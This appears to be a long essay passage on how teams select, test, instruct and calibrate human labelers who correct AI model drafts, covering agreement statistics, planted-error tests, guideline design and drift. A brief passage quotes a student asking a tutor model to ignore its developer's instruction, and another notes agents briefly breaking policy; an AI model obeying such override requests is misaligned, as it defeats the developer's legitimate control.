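A longer test measures agreement more precisely, but the researchers' answers may be a poor standard. The researchers in the 2020 summary project agreed with one another 73% of the time. At that rate, a researcher who took a 40-item test marked against a colleague's answers, with a cutoff of 75%, would pass only 47% of the time.

A high cutoff in such a case favours people who share one researcher's taste. A test might have 40 comparisons. In 24 of them, one answer contains a factual error. In the other 16, both answers are sound but one is shorter, and the researcher who wrote the key prefers short answers. One candidate, who also prefers short answers, spots the error in 19 of the 24 and matches the key on 14 of the 16, which gives a score of 33 out of 40, or 82.5%. Another, who prefers fuller explanations, spots the error in 23 but matches the key on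 only 6 of the 16, which gives 29 out of 40, or 72.5%. A cutoff of 80% would pass the first candidate and fail the second, even though the second is better at spotting errors.

Developers can reasonably reply that they decide how their model should behave, and that a labeler who prefers long answers will spoil the data for a model that is supposed to be brief. But if they want brevity, they can write that in the guideline and test whether candidates follow it. When candidates have to guess an unwritten preference, the test measures how closely they resemble the researcher, and it may screen out minority views along with careless work.

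The problem is worse when the subject is values. *D2VBench* (2026), a set of everyday moral dilemmas, required annotators to have "no obvious value biases" and a kappa above 0.75 against expert answers on 50 items. Someone who thinks a daughter should put her career before her father's wishes may fail such a test because the experts thought otherwise, and the score would not show whether that person disagreed with the experts or misread the question.

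Several researchers need to answer each item separately to find out which items are contested. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) recommends this as a way to check whether labelers disagree with researchers in general or just with one of them. The researchers need to answer before they discuss the items. Stiennon and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but a candidate who missed the discussion can't be expected to reach the same conclusions.

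The team can then give each candidate two scores. The first covers items where all the researchers agreed independently and a document or calculation supports the answer. A cutoff of 90% may be fair for these. The second covers contested items, where a candidate could get credit for any answer that at least one researcher gave, or for giving a good reason. Martynov and colleagues did something similar for their Russian-language project. They required a match of 0.7 with the reference answers, but when a candidate's score differed from the reference, a supervisor in the subject read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the difference was.

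Some mistakes also matter more than others. For *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020), three experts labeled the screening sentences, and the researchers weighted each mistake based on the correct label and the one the participant chose. By this measure, 101 of 405 participants were top quality.

Researchers who choose labelers may also unintentionally favour people whose answers support the result they hope for. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team handled recruitment and all contact with the 46 annotators. That team could exclude people only on grounds unrelated to the measures under comparison, such as failed attention checks or low agreement with other annotators. It excluded one person, and the researchers reported the main result both without that person's reviews (72.4%) and with them (72.3%). Any project can make the same comparison afterwards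 with almost no extra work.

### Planting errors in fluent drafts

Even a fair agreement test leaves out the main skill in joint work, which is spotting errors in a single draft. Someone comparing two answers can see that their dates differ, but an editor with one confidently worded draft has nothing to show that its date is wrong. OpenAI's critic models later found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT's training data that labelers working alone had passed as flawless.

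Ziegler and colleagues suggested in 2019 that labelers might describe what is wrong with a summary, or correct it, instead of ranking it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real. The mathematics project came closest to making this an entrance test. Candidates marked the wrong steps in a model's solution, and researchers had decided in advance which steps a labeler could reasonably reject. But nearly 87% of the solutions that successful candidates went on to label ended in a wrong answer, and the labelers were shown the right one. They therefore knew there was usually an error to find, whereas an editor of a good model's drafts mostly reads text that needs no change.

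A team can build a test for that work from its own model's drafts:

1. Collect about 60 drafts on the subjects that labelers will handle. Two people who know the subject check each one separately, and the team drops any draft they can't both accept.
2. Plant one error in half of them. In reply to a tenant who has pasted in a lease with a 60-day notice period, the draft might say 30 days in its third paragraph. In a reply about painkillers for a cold, the planter might delete the warning that many cold remedies already contain paracetamol. Reword the surrounding sentences so that the style doesn't give the change away.
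3. Give the altered drafts to another qualified person who doesn't know where the errors are. Replace any error that this person can't find or doesn't think is an error.
4. Let candidates work with the same software, sources and time limit as in production. Tell them that some drafts are fine, but not how many, and ask them to correct whatever is wrong.
5. Record separately how many planted errors they repaired and how many sound drafts they changed. A person then reads the changes to sound drafts, because a harmless rewording is less serious than a new mistake.

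The two counts measure undercorrection (accepting a wrong draft) and overcorrection (changing a right one). A single score would hide the difference, as these three invented candidates show. Each sees 20 drafts with an error and 20 without.

| Candidate | Errors repaired | Sound drafts changed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 65% |
| B | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 65% |
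| C | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 80% |

Candidates A and B have identical overall scores, but A trusts the model too much and B trusts it too little. If each edited 1,000 production drafts, 100 of which contained an error, A would leave 70 errors in the data. B would leave only 10 but would change 540 sound drafts. Even C, clearly the best of the three, would change 135 sound drafts while repairing 75 wrong ones. A team that counts only the errors found will hire people like B, whose overcorrection matters more as the model improves.

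Twenty planted errors are too few for a firm judgement. C's 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%, so the team should treat the result as provisional and add hidden items later. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the model's own, so a good test would include some real ones that experts have found. People who know they are being tested will also read more suspiciously than they do after 200 acceptable drafts in ordinary work, so their scores are best treated as an upper limit on how they will perform in the job. A questionnaire can't replace watching someone correct a draft, but it might add something, since attitudes to AI may help to predict accuracy.

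### Interviews run by AI

On many labour platforms in 2026, software screens candidates before they take any test of this kind. The Turkish news site Bianet describes video interviews run by avatars with names such as Zara and Maya. The software evaluates the technical depth of the answers, counts filler words and words per minute, and supposedly infers how logically a candidate thinks from cadence, enunciation and pacing. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants.

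Applicants trade advice on Reddit about how to pass, and people with doctorates and experience of AI work complain that they can see no pattern in who gets hired. These complaints are weak evidence against the interviews, because a company that rejects 98% of applicants will turn away many well-qualified people however it chooses, and those it hires have little reason to ask for help. The interviews also pose a privacy risk. In April 2026, workers brought several class-action suits against Mercor after a security breach at another company exposed recorded interviews and facial data.

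Bianet reports no evidence on whether interview scores predict the quality of later work, and the platforms don't seem to have published any. The speech measures are especially doubtful, because labelers who correct drafts work silently and in writing, and a careful reader may speak slowly or speak English as a third language. The questions about technical depth are more plausible predictors, though explaining tax law to an avatar is a different skill from noticing that a draft uses last year's tax threshold.

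A platform could find out whether applicants with high interview scores find more errors by admitting a few hundred applicants at random, whatever their scores, and giving them all the same drafts with planted errors. Its existing records are not enough because they cover only the people who passed.

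## Writing the guidelines

Labelers shouldn't have to guess what the researchers like, because the team can write its preferences into the guidelines before work starts. A missing rule can spoil a whole dataset, as the lack of a rule about copying did for OpenAI's 2019 summaries.

The table below condenses the guidelines for an invented project in which labelers correct a model's replies to questions about food at home. The last four rows are needed only because a model writes the first draft.

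| Part | What the labeler reads |
|---|---|
| Purpose | These replies will train a model that people consult on a phone while they cook. |
| Definitions | A reply is accurate if a national food-safety agency's current advice supports every safety claim in it. |
| Priorities | Accuracy comes first, then a direct answer, then brevity. |
| Worked examples | Each has a draft, the final reply and a sentence explaining the decision. |
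| Hard cases | If the user has already eaten the food, describe the symptoms to watch for. |
| Gaps | If no rule fits, choose "not covered", write what you would have done and move on. |
| What to check | Look up every time, temperature and quantity. Then ask what a cook needs to know that the draft leaves out. |
| When to edit | Edit if the main advice is right. Leave clear sentences alone, even if you would have put them differently. |
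| When to start again | Discard the draft if its main advice is wrong or you would have to change over half of it. |
| Outside tools | You may use a search engine, but not the AI summary above its results. Don't use any other language model. |

Knowing the purpose of a task helps labelers with questions that nobody foresaw. A labeler who knows that the reader is standing at a stove will put the cooking time before the history of the dish.

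The entry for gaps matters because labelers who are forced to choose will pick an answer even when the guidelines don't cover the item. Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues at a French research unit recommend an "I don't know" label for this reason in *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026). In the invented project, labelers who flag a gap also write down what they would have done, which gives the team a proposed rule. They'll flag items only if a flagged item pays as much as a finished one.

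Pay also affects whether labelers follow the rule on starting again. A labeler paid by the item loses money by discarding a draft, and so will be tempted to patch a reply even when its main advice is wrong. Even a careful patch tends to keep the draft's order and emphasis, so more of the model's judgement remains than a reader would guess from the number of changed words.

### Whose view should labelers apply?

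Before writing any rules, a team has to decide whether labelers should apply its view or give their own. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls a guideline prescriptive if it sets out one view for all labelers to apply, and descriptive if it asks them for their own. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its policy needs prescriptive data, while a researcher who wants to know what different groups find hateful needs descriptive data.

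Three randomly assigned groups of 20 people judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Fleiss' kappa, shown in the table, is similar to Cohen's kappa but measures agreement among more than two people.

| Question | Further guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
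| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition did not agree measurably more than people who gave their personal feelings, and both groups tended to disagree about the same posts. A developer who tells labelers that replies must be "helpful and harmless", with a sentence to explain each word, may therefore be collecting personal opinions without realizing it. The experiment used yes-or-no labels on short posts. Edited replies can differ in many more ways, so agreement on edits is probably harder to achieve.

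Under a prescriptive guideline, a disagreement means that somebody misapplied a rule or the rule was unclear, and the team can find out which and fix it. Under a descriptive guideline, two different answers may be what the team wanted to learn, or one of them may be a mistake, and the labels alone don't show which. Röttger and colleagues conclude that agreement scores under descriptive guidelines can measure at most how subjective a task is, not how well people did it. Descriptive data also needs many people per item to represent a population. They cite a project that collected labels from 641 people on only 15 posts.

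High agreement under a prescriptive guideline shows only that people applied the policy, which may be bad. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in putting the policy in writing, because outsiders can then challenge it. But outsiders need to be able to read it first. Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators, for example, reached the press through a whistleblower in 2021.

Most projects that train a model's answers for a product need prescriptive guidelines, because the developer wants the model to behave consistently. A team that does want labelers' own views should ask for them before showing a draft. If labelers are instead asked to edit a model's reply about lending money to a brother until it matches their own opinion, reading the reply may influence that opinion.

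### Putting the criteria in order

A prescriptive guideline needs an order of priority because good qualities conflict. When labelers produced InstructGPT's training data, for example, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. OpenAI explained in its 2022 paper that the evaluation order matched its real priorities, but that training on that order would have required difficult design decisions, which it left for later.

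Suppose a shop owner asks for an advertisement saying that vitamin C tablets prevent colds. A labeler following the training order would write it as requested. A labeler following the evaluation order would change the claim, because trials have not found that the tablets prevent colds in most people. Both labelers would be following their instructions, but a model trained on the first advertisement would lose marks in the evaluation for making the same claim.

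As an exception to the evaluation order, labelers could prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was much more helpful and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. A strict order would let a trivial inaccuracy outweigh any amount of usefulness.

OpenAI has since published many of its priorities in the Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. When it released the first version in May 2024, OpenAI said it intended researchers and labelers to use the document as a guideline for creating training data, but had not yet used it in that form. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's own rules take precedence, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's instructions, and then defaults that developers and users can change.

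In one example from the first version of the Model Spec, a developer has told a model acting as a mathematics tutor to give hints instead of solutions, and a student asks it to ignore that and solve the problem. The preferred reply sticks to hints because the developer's instruction outranks the student's. A labeler who thought only of the student's request would write out the solution. Labelers would still need separate instructions about their own work, such as when to discard a draft and which tools to use, because the Model Spec covers the behavior of models.

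### One question under two rules

In the invented food project, a user writes, "I left chicken soup on the stove overnight. Can I eat it if I boil it?" The model's draft reply is to boil it for ten minutes to kill the bacteria. The only relevant rule in the guidelines is that replies about safety should be "helpful and suitably cautious".

Both labelers correct the draft because they know that some bacteria leave toxins that survive boiling. The first writes, "Throw the soup away. Boiling kills bacteria, but some of them leave toxins that it doesn't destroy." The second explains that agencies advise discarding food left out for more than two hours, gives the same reason, and adds that many people eat such soup without falling ill, so the choice is the user's. Both replies are reasonable under the rule, but the labelers differ over whether the model should tell an adult what to do.

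The team rewrites the rule: "If official advice is to discard the food, tell the user to discard it in the first sentence and give the reason in the second. Don't estimate the user's risk unless the user asks. If the user has already eaten the food, follow the rule on symptoms instead." The second labeler's reply now breaks the rule, and both labelers would write something close to the first reply.

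The revision produced agreement by adopting one labeler's view of how much to leave to the user. A rule that always required an estimate of the risk would have produced just as much agreement but led to a different model. Later readers of the data will see a consistent policy, but they will not be able to tell that half the labelers in this case would have chosen otherwise.

Teams often break such a rule into criteria for scoring answers. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tests models on Saudi dialect and culture, requires each criterion to test exactly one thing. A criterion such as "tells the user to discard the soup and explains the toxins" fails because a reply can do one without the other. Together, the criteria must also cover the whole correct answer without overlapping. "Mentions toxins" and "explains why boiling isn't enough" overlap because the same sentence would meet both.

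For PRBench, a test from Scale AI, experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task. A judge marks each criterion true or false, and some criteria deduct points for faults. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) used PRBench's hardest legal questions to test a model that Thomson Reuters trained for legal, tax and news work. Before using a list of criteria like this, its writer can ask another professional to score a few answers with it, without further explanation. If that person's scores differ from the writer's, the list leaves out part of the writer's standard.

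An agreed answer may help more than a list of criteria. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had language models grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised the scores and reduced their reliability from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the graders were models, and exam questions come with official answers. The soup question had no official answer until the team decided how directly the model should speak.

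### Examples that labelers copy

People copy more from examples than the team intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets for testing how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written most of the material, usually questions, after reading instructions with about eight examples. The paper identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples and searched the collected data for it. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the collected data.

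In one part of a dataset about time, all three examples in the guidelines began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions people wrote, although there are many other ways to ask about an event's duration. In five datasets, a pattern from the examples was even more common in the data than in the examples. Those five had relatively many examples, so adding more of the same kind does not solve the problem.

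The match could have arisen because some questions naturally take a certain form. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples, and ten responded.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions using "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| Questions using "what is the name" | 8% | 32% |
| Different patterns, first task | 10 | 4 |
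| Different patterns, second task | 9 | 5 |

Ten students is a small sample, but the differences are large and match the pattern across the datasets. The copying also affected models trained on the data. Averaged over seven datasets, small models trained only on questions with the common pattern scored 55.9 on similar questions and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was narrower for larger models, and even those were tiny by present standards.

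These people were writing new questions, where variety is valuable. When labelers correct drafts, the team wants them to copy the decisions in the examples but not the wording. If all the worked examples make the draft shorter, labelers may conclude that shortening is the job. The food guideline would do better with three examples on different subjects and in different styles: one draft left unchanged, one with a single number corrected, and one discarded.

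Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each person a different random sample. They also recommend checking for repeated word patterns during collection. When people work with a model, the team would have to compare the finished targets with both the guideline's examples and the model's drafts, since a repeated phrase could have come from either.

### Finding faults before labelers do

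Experts' time is expensive, so it is worth finding a guideline's faults before the experts start work. Chen and colleagues base their check on a study by Ruan, Wang and Wan, who analysed instructions for human evaluation from leading language-technology conferences and found that 77% had at least one of eight types of weakness. One type is a catch-all "other". The remaining seven appear here with invented examples from the food project.

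| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | "Keep replies short", with no length |
| Unclear rating scale | Scores from 1 to 5, with only 1 and 5 explained |
| Missing edge case | No rule for a user who has already eaten the food |
| Assumed knowledge | "Apply the two-hour rule", with no explanation of it |
| Inflexible instruction | "Always use Celsius", even for a user who wrote in Fahrenheit |
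| Unconscious bias | Worked examples that all assume the user owns a refrigerator |
| Ethical oversight | No warning that some questions concern deliberate poisoning |

At Thomson Reuters, a model first drafts the guideline from a definition of the task, the possible labels and the known hard cases. A person then revises it against the list, partly because bias and ethical problems need human judgement. A model checks the revised version for remaining weaknesses before experts try it in a calibration round. Chen and colleagues believe this process closes most of the gaps before that round, but their description gives no figures for how many faults the model catches.

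This procedure also lets the model influence the rules by which people will judge its drafts. If it doesn't identify an omission as a fault, it is unlikely to write a rule against it or detect that the rule is missing. A team could reduce this risk by having a person list the important faults before reading the model's version.

Another way to test a guideline is to have a model apply it and see where the model goes wrong. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, using the instructions experts had followed to mark disease names in a collection of medical abstracts. New human annotators usually learn unwritten conventions by practising and discussing their mistakes. A model has only the written guideline, so its errors can show what the guideline leaves out.

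GPT-4o marked the diseases, and the researchers scored it by F1, which combines the share of its marks that were right with the share of the correct marks that it found. A perfect score is 1.

| Instructions | All diseases | Phrases naming several diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Brief task description | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Original guideline | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Guideline revised by a model | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Guideline revised by a person, using the model's report | 0.58 | 0.07 |

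The guideline helped, and each revision raised the overall score. But the revisions ruined the results for phrases that name several diseases at once, such as "breast and ovarian cancer". A team that watched only the overall score would have missed this. Even the best version scored well below 0.8, the target the researchers had based on the lowest agreement between human annotators.

Some of the errors revealed conventions that the guideline did not state. GPT-4o often skipped "tumor", which can mean a lump rather than a disease. The experts had marked it because their medical vocabulary lists it with cancer. A newcomer with only the guideline might well have skipped it too.

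Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, turned this into a cycle and tried it with GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. A model annotates ten documents, and software finds the most frequent type of disagreement with the experts' answers. A model explains the pattern, writes a rule with an exception and inserts it into the guideline. If agreement on the ten documents doesn't improve, the researchers discard the change. They measure the final result on 100 other documents. They report that the method can improve guidelines but leaves much room for improvement.

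One of the new rules told annotators to mark "coordinated headless phenotype/pathology complements", which means that in "patients with anemia, lymphadenopathy and rash", each condition gets its own mark. A model may follow the rule as written, but most people would need it explained, so a guideline that works better for a model can be harder for labelers to use.

The method also needs correct answers in advance, and it pushes the guideline towards those answers, including the experts' mistakes. Marking names in abstracts is a much narrower task than correcting a reply, which usually has several good corrected versions. In guidelines for joint work, a model's failures are best used to find passages to reread. Its success doesn't show that people will understand the text in the same way.

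### When a rule changes

Guidelines change once people use them, and the food project now has replies about leftovers that follow two different rules. Training on both would teach the model contradictory lessons, so the team needs to know which rules each labeler was following.

A simple scheme is enough for numbering versions of the guideline. The team moves from version 1.4 to 2.0 when a change makes a previously correct target wrong, and from 1.4 to 1.5 when it only adds an example or clearer wording. With each target, the team records the guideline's version number and the name of the model that wrote the draft. Boudoua and colleagues advise storing the guideline with the data so that later users can see what the labels meant.

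Labelers can also record which rule decided a case. Almost no annotators did this in the labeling projects that *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reviews. Without these records, a team that changes a rule has to search all its data for targets that depended on the old one.

Suppose the food project has 6,000 targets from version 1, and the records link 400 of them to the rule on discarding food. Labelers can review those 400 in 40 hours, at six minutes each. They then check a random 100 of the other 5,600, because people don't always record the right rule. If one of the 100 conflicts with the new rule, the best estimate is that 56 of the 5,600 do, but the true number could be anything from one or two to about 300. Whether to search further depends on how much harm an outdated reply could do.

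If the team can't do the review, it can drop all 400 examples and lose under 7% of its data. If the change affects only formatting and mixing the old and new formats does no harm, the team can leave the old targets alone. It can also pair a corrected target with the original as preference data, much as NVIDIA's team kept both versions of its redone edits. This works best if the two replies differ only where the rule changed, since a reward model might otherwise learn to score the newer reply higher for its length or tone.

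The team also has to update its gold items, the hidden tasks with fixed answers that it uses to test labelers. If the soup question still has its old answer, the test will penalise labelers who follow the new rule.

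## Training and calibrating people before and during production

Labelers who have read the same guideline still apply it differently until they compare their decisions. Teams therefore hold calibration sessions, in which people label the same items separately, compare answers and agree on how the guideline applies. Labelers practice before these sessions, and checks continue afterward for as long as the team produces data.

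### From practice to production

New labelers start with practice items and get feedback after each one. In the food project, a labeler might correct a draft about reheating rice, then read the team lead's correction and the reasons for it. If feedback came only at the end of the day, someone who misunderstood when to discard a draft would repeat the mistake all day. Practice should also include difficult cases. For *StemBind* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, annotators studied boundary cases before they labeled anything for the dataset. GPT-5 and Claude drafted some of the material, but two people and an expert made the final decision on each item.

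Some errors read so fluently that new labelers need practice to notice them. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki et al., 2025) gives examples from the state-funded project that built the PLLuM models. In a Polish email, the line after a greeting that ends in a comma starts with a lowercase letter, but models often capitalise it, as in English. One GPT-4-style email opened with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which sounds unnatural in Polish. Fewer than 100 well-written emails were enough to teach the PLLuM models the Polish conventions. Equally few could presumably have taught them the wrong conventions if untrained labelers had left the capitals in.

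Training can also make labelers write more like a model, even before they correct any drafts. Pęzik and colleagues point out that people who write training answers have to learn the style of chatbots, which has become a recognisable kind of language.

After practice, everyone does the same batch separately, so the team has a record of what each person thought before any discussion. This batch should contain many hard cases, since people learn little from comparing answers to easy ones. Agreement on this batch will therefore be lower than in production. If people agree on 95% of ordinary items and 60% of hard ones, they'll agree on 77.5% of a batch that is half hard, but on 91.5% of production items if only one in ten is hard.

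The leads then compare the labelers' decisions, because labelers word their edits differently even when they agree. They check whether each labeler discarded the draft, which facts they changed, and what they added or cut. For example, the model might answer a question about storing soup and add an unrequested sentence about freezing it, which 11 of 20 labelers keep and 9 delete.

In the discussion, each person gives a reason, which shows whether they slipped, lacked some knowledge or followed a different part of the guideline. Here both groups can cite a rule, because the guideline asks for brevity but also says to leave clear sentences alone. Discussion doesn't have to end in agreement on every item. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, had annotators go over their disagreements with an adjudicator, partly to decide when they should call a case undecidable. *Distilling Expert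 Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a project in which a larger group of experts settles deep disagreements between reasonable experts. The project uses their labels to check a model that grades answers, so the procedure is untested on edited drafts.

Next, the leads revise the rule. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* also recommends looking for patterns, because repeated disagreement over one standard may mean the standard itself needs work. In the soup case, the new rule might be to keep an unrequested tip if it is one sentence long and could prevent illness or waste. The leads have to write this into the guideline, because otherwise only the people who were in the room will know it, and they may forget it.

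The team then tests the revised rule on a batch of items that nobody has discussed. Labelers who do well enough enter production, and the others practise what they got wrong and try another fresh batch. The team can keep the calibration items as data once it has settled their answers, but it should leave them out of its agreement figures. The two chemistry specialists who labeled reactions for *FREA* (2026) settled 50 calibration items together, kept the 41 that belonged to the dataset, and measured agreement only on the 759 they had labeled separately under the final rules.

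OpenAI already worked in much this way for its 2020 summarization project. Stiennon and colleagues trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and kept measuring their agreement with the researchers. A shared chat room resolves confusion quickly, but it can also pass on preferences that are never written into the guideline, and labelers who miss the conversation won't learn them. These labelers' higher agreement with researchers can't be attributed to training alone, because OpenAI had also changed how it hired people and what it asked them to do.

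### Agreement on items people have already discussed

*SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest improvements after calibration. Two science education researchers scored school lessons on 13 criteria. They used official reviews of the longer units that contained the lessons, so they had to work out which parts of a review applied to which lesson. After a first round, a senior colleague led two meetings about their disagreements. The pair agreed on decision rules, revised their first answers and then separately scored the same lessons again.

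| | Lessons | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meetings | 29 | 60.6% | 0.23 |
| After the meetings | The same 29 | 89.7% | 0.72 |
| During the main work | 24 | 95% | 0.86 |

The second row overstates what they learned, because they had already discussed the disputed scores and may have remembered the outcome. If they repeated every score they had first agreed on, they could have reached 89.7% by remembering the settled answer for about three quarters of the rest, without getting any better at scoring a new lesson.

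The third row is better evidence, although Li and colleagues don't say whether any of the 24 lessons came from the original 29. If most were new, the rules do seem to have carried over to new lessons. The 95% still applies only to the lessons that both people scored, out of 273 in the full dataset.

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that measured agreement on new material throughout. The whole research team first labeled 100 messages between patients and clinicians together, in batches of 20. Two annotators then worked separately on 13 batches of 50 new messages. Their kappa was 0.67 on the first batch and 0.76 on the last, with a median of 0.74. The rise of 0.09 is much smaller than the one in SciEval, but it can't be due to annotators remembering the messages, because each batch was new. Some of it may be luck, since one batch of 50 can be easier than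 another. The team also kept updating its manual after audits, so the rules and the annotators may both have improved.

### When raw agreement rises and kappa doesn't

Raw agreement can also rise because people start giving one answer more often. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague judged 120 conversations in which a model acted as a customer-service agent. One question was whether the agent had complied with company policy, and they agreed on 65.0% of the conversations. They then met once, as planned in advance, clarified the criterion and judged all 120 again separately. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306.

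The new criterion counted a conversation as compliant if it ended in a permitted state, even if the agent had broken a rule on the way and then corrected itself. Both people therefore answered "compliant" more often. The published statistics imply these counts for the second round:

| | Second person: compliant | Second person: not compliant |
|---|---|---|
| First person: compliant | 76 | 24 |
| First person: not compliant | 7 | 13 |

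The two raters agreed on 89 of the 120 conversations, a rate 9 percentage points higher than in the first round. But one labeled 100 conversations "compliant" and the other 83, which raised chance agreement from about 49% to about 63% and left kappa almost unchanged. At least one rater found a violation in 44 conversations, but both found one in only 13.

Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. It estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to one answer becoming common. The session would look like a success to a team that reported only AC1 and useless to one that reported only kappa. Im reports both, but a table of counts like the one above is easier to interpret than either because it shows that the remaining disagreement is over violations.

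The meeting also changed what the labels mean. Some conversations in which the model briefly breaks a rule are now labelled compliant, even if the developer wants a model that never breaks one.

It was sensible to plan a single recalibration and then stop. Suppose a team must reach 80% agreement on a batch of 40 items, and its true rate is 75%. It has a 30% chance of reaching the target by luck. If it can try up to three batches, the chance rises to 66%, even if nobody has learned anything.

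### Clearer rules, better skill and deference

Agreement on fresh items may rise for at least three reasons. The rule may be clearer, so that anyone who reads it would decide the same way. People may have become more skilled at applying it, for instance by learning to check the storage time in every draft. Or they may have learned what the senior person likes. If a food scientist says in the first session that she always mentions freezing, the others may start mentioning it too, regardless of the guideline.

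Secret first votes show some of this. Everyone records an answer before the discussion and another one after it, and nobody sees the others' votes. The team then repeats the exercise with fresh items. These are results for two invented groups:

| | First vote, first batch | Vote after discussion | First vote, fresh batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 62% | 94% | 63% |
| Group B | 62% | 88% | 81% |

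Group A looks better in the session, but its members learn almost nothing they can use on the next batch. They may have deferred to the senior person on each item, or found good arguments that applied only to that item. Group B has learned something that applies to new cases.

The team can test whether the rule is responsible by giving the revised guideline to a few people who have had the same practice but didn't attend the sessions. If they also reach about 80% on the fresh batch, the written rule probably accounts for most of the improvement. If they reach 65%, Group B has gained skill or has unwritten conventions.

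Skill should also make people more accurate on items where a document or calculation settles the answer. Deference makes them agree more with the senior person, whether that person is right or wrong. The food scientist can therefore vote secretly too, and the team can look at the items she gets wrong. If labelers share more of her mistakes after training than before, they have learned to predict her. Secret voting alone would not reveal this, because labelers who know her taste can follow it in private.

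In a project that applies one policy, the senior person may well have the right to decide. The team should then write the decision into the guideline. Otherwise the data will reflect one person's preferences while appearing to show that 20 people agreed.

### A newcomer joins

People who join later show how much of a group's agreement depends on shared experience. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), three people decided whether news articles and Reddit posts expressed stigma. In the second round, all three gave the same answer for 62% of texts. A doctoral student who specialised in stigma then replaced a professor, and agreement fell to 39% in the third round.

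The texts changed between these rounds, and the team introduced a more explicit decision rule. Neither change seems to explain the fall in agreement, because the two people who stayed agreed with each other on 68% of texts before the changes and 69% after. The newcomer agreed with one of them on only 54% of texts and with the other on 55%.

The newcomer found stigma in 67% of the texts, compared with 30% and 25% for the other two. Even if the newcomer had flagged every text the other two flagged, agreement with them could not have exceeded 63% and 58%, respectively. Most of the disagreement therefore came from how readily each person identified stigma, which a qualification in the subject doesn't determine. The figures don't establish who was right. The newcomer may have misunderstood the rule, or the other two may have shared a narrow view of stigma that nobody had written down.

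Baes and colleagues gave the same question to language models, which were under no pressure to agree with a senior colleague. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 28% of texts as stigmatising when its instructions included a definition and examples. Adding the annotators' decision rules lowered this to about 17%, close to the 19% in the final human labels. But the model also found fewer of the stigmatising texts, 36% instead of 54%. A written rule can lead two readers to flag similar shares of texts without flagging the same ones, so a team should check both the shares and the agreement on individual texts.

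### Drift and requalification

The way people work also changes after they enter production. They read faster, forget rules they seldom need, or grow used to an error that appears in many drafts. Teams call this drift and check for it by hiding gold items among the ordinary work.

*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in unusual detail. Fourteen Bangladeshi undergraduates labeled about 200,000 comments on the country's 2024 uprising as positive, neutral or negative. To qualify, they needed a kappa of at least 0.65, and all 14 passed with scores from 0.66 to 0.81. Gold items made up 2% of the main work. Anyone whose agreement fell too low had to stop, retrain on the kinds of comment they had misjudged and qualify again. Senior staff reviewed the affected batches, and the team relabeled them where necessary.

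Two people labeled each comment, so each student produced about 28,500 labels over eight months and saw roughly 570 gold items, or 16 a week. Sixteen items are too few to tell whether a student labeled badly that week, but after a month the team would have about 70. By then the student would have labeled about 3,500 comments, so the team had to be able to go back and redo them.

Projects in which people correct drafts need a higher share of gold items. At the same rate, a labeler who finishes 100 drafts a week would see only two gold items a week and take about eight months to collect 70.

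Gold items can also catch drift that agreement between labelers misses, because two people who drift in the same direction will still agree. If everyone on the food project gradually starts accepting "a few days" where the guideline requires a number, kappa won't fall. A team can also slip in drafts that the same people corrected three months earlier and see whether they make the same decisions. For the comments from Bangladesh, two senior validators who hadn't settled any of the disagreements relabeled 2,000 comments, 400 from each of the five phases of the crisis, without seeing the final labels. Their labels matched the final ones 94.2% of the time.

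Gold answers can go out of date when the material changes. During the uprising, a comment that sounded positive one week could be sarcastic the next. In joint work, a new version of the model has a similar effect, because its errors may differ from those the labelers practised on. When several labelers start failing the same gold item, the team should check the item before it pauses anyone. It makes sense to requalify everyone after a change of model or a major change to the guideline, and to requalify anyone who returns from a long absence. Each test needs fresh items, or people will pass by remembering the old ones.

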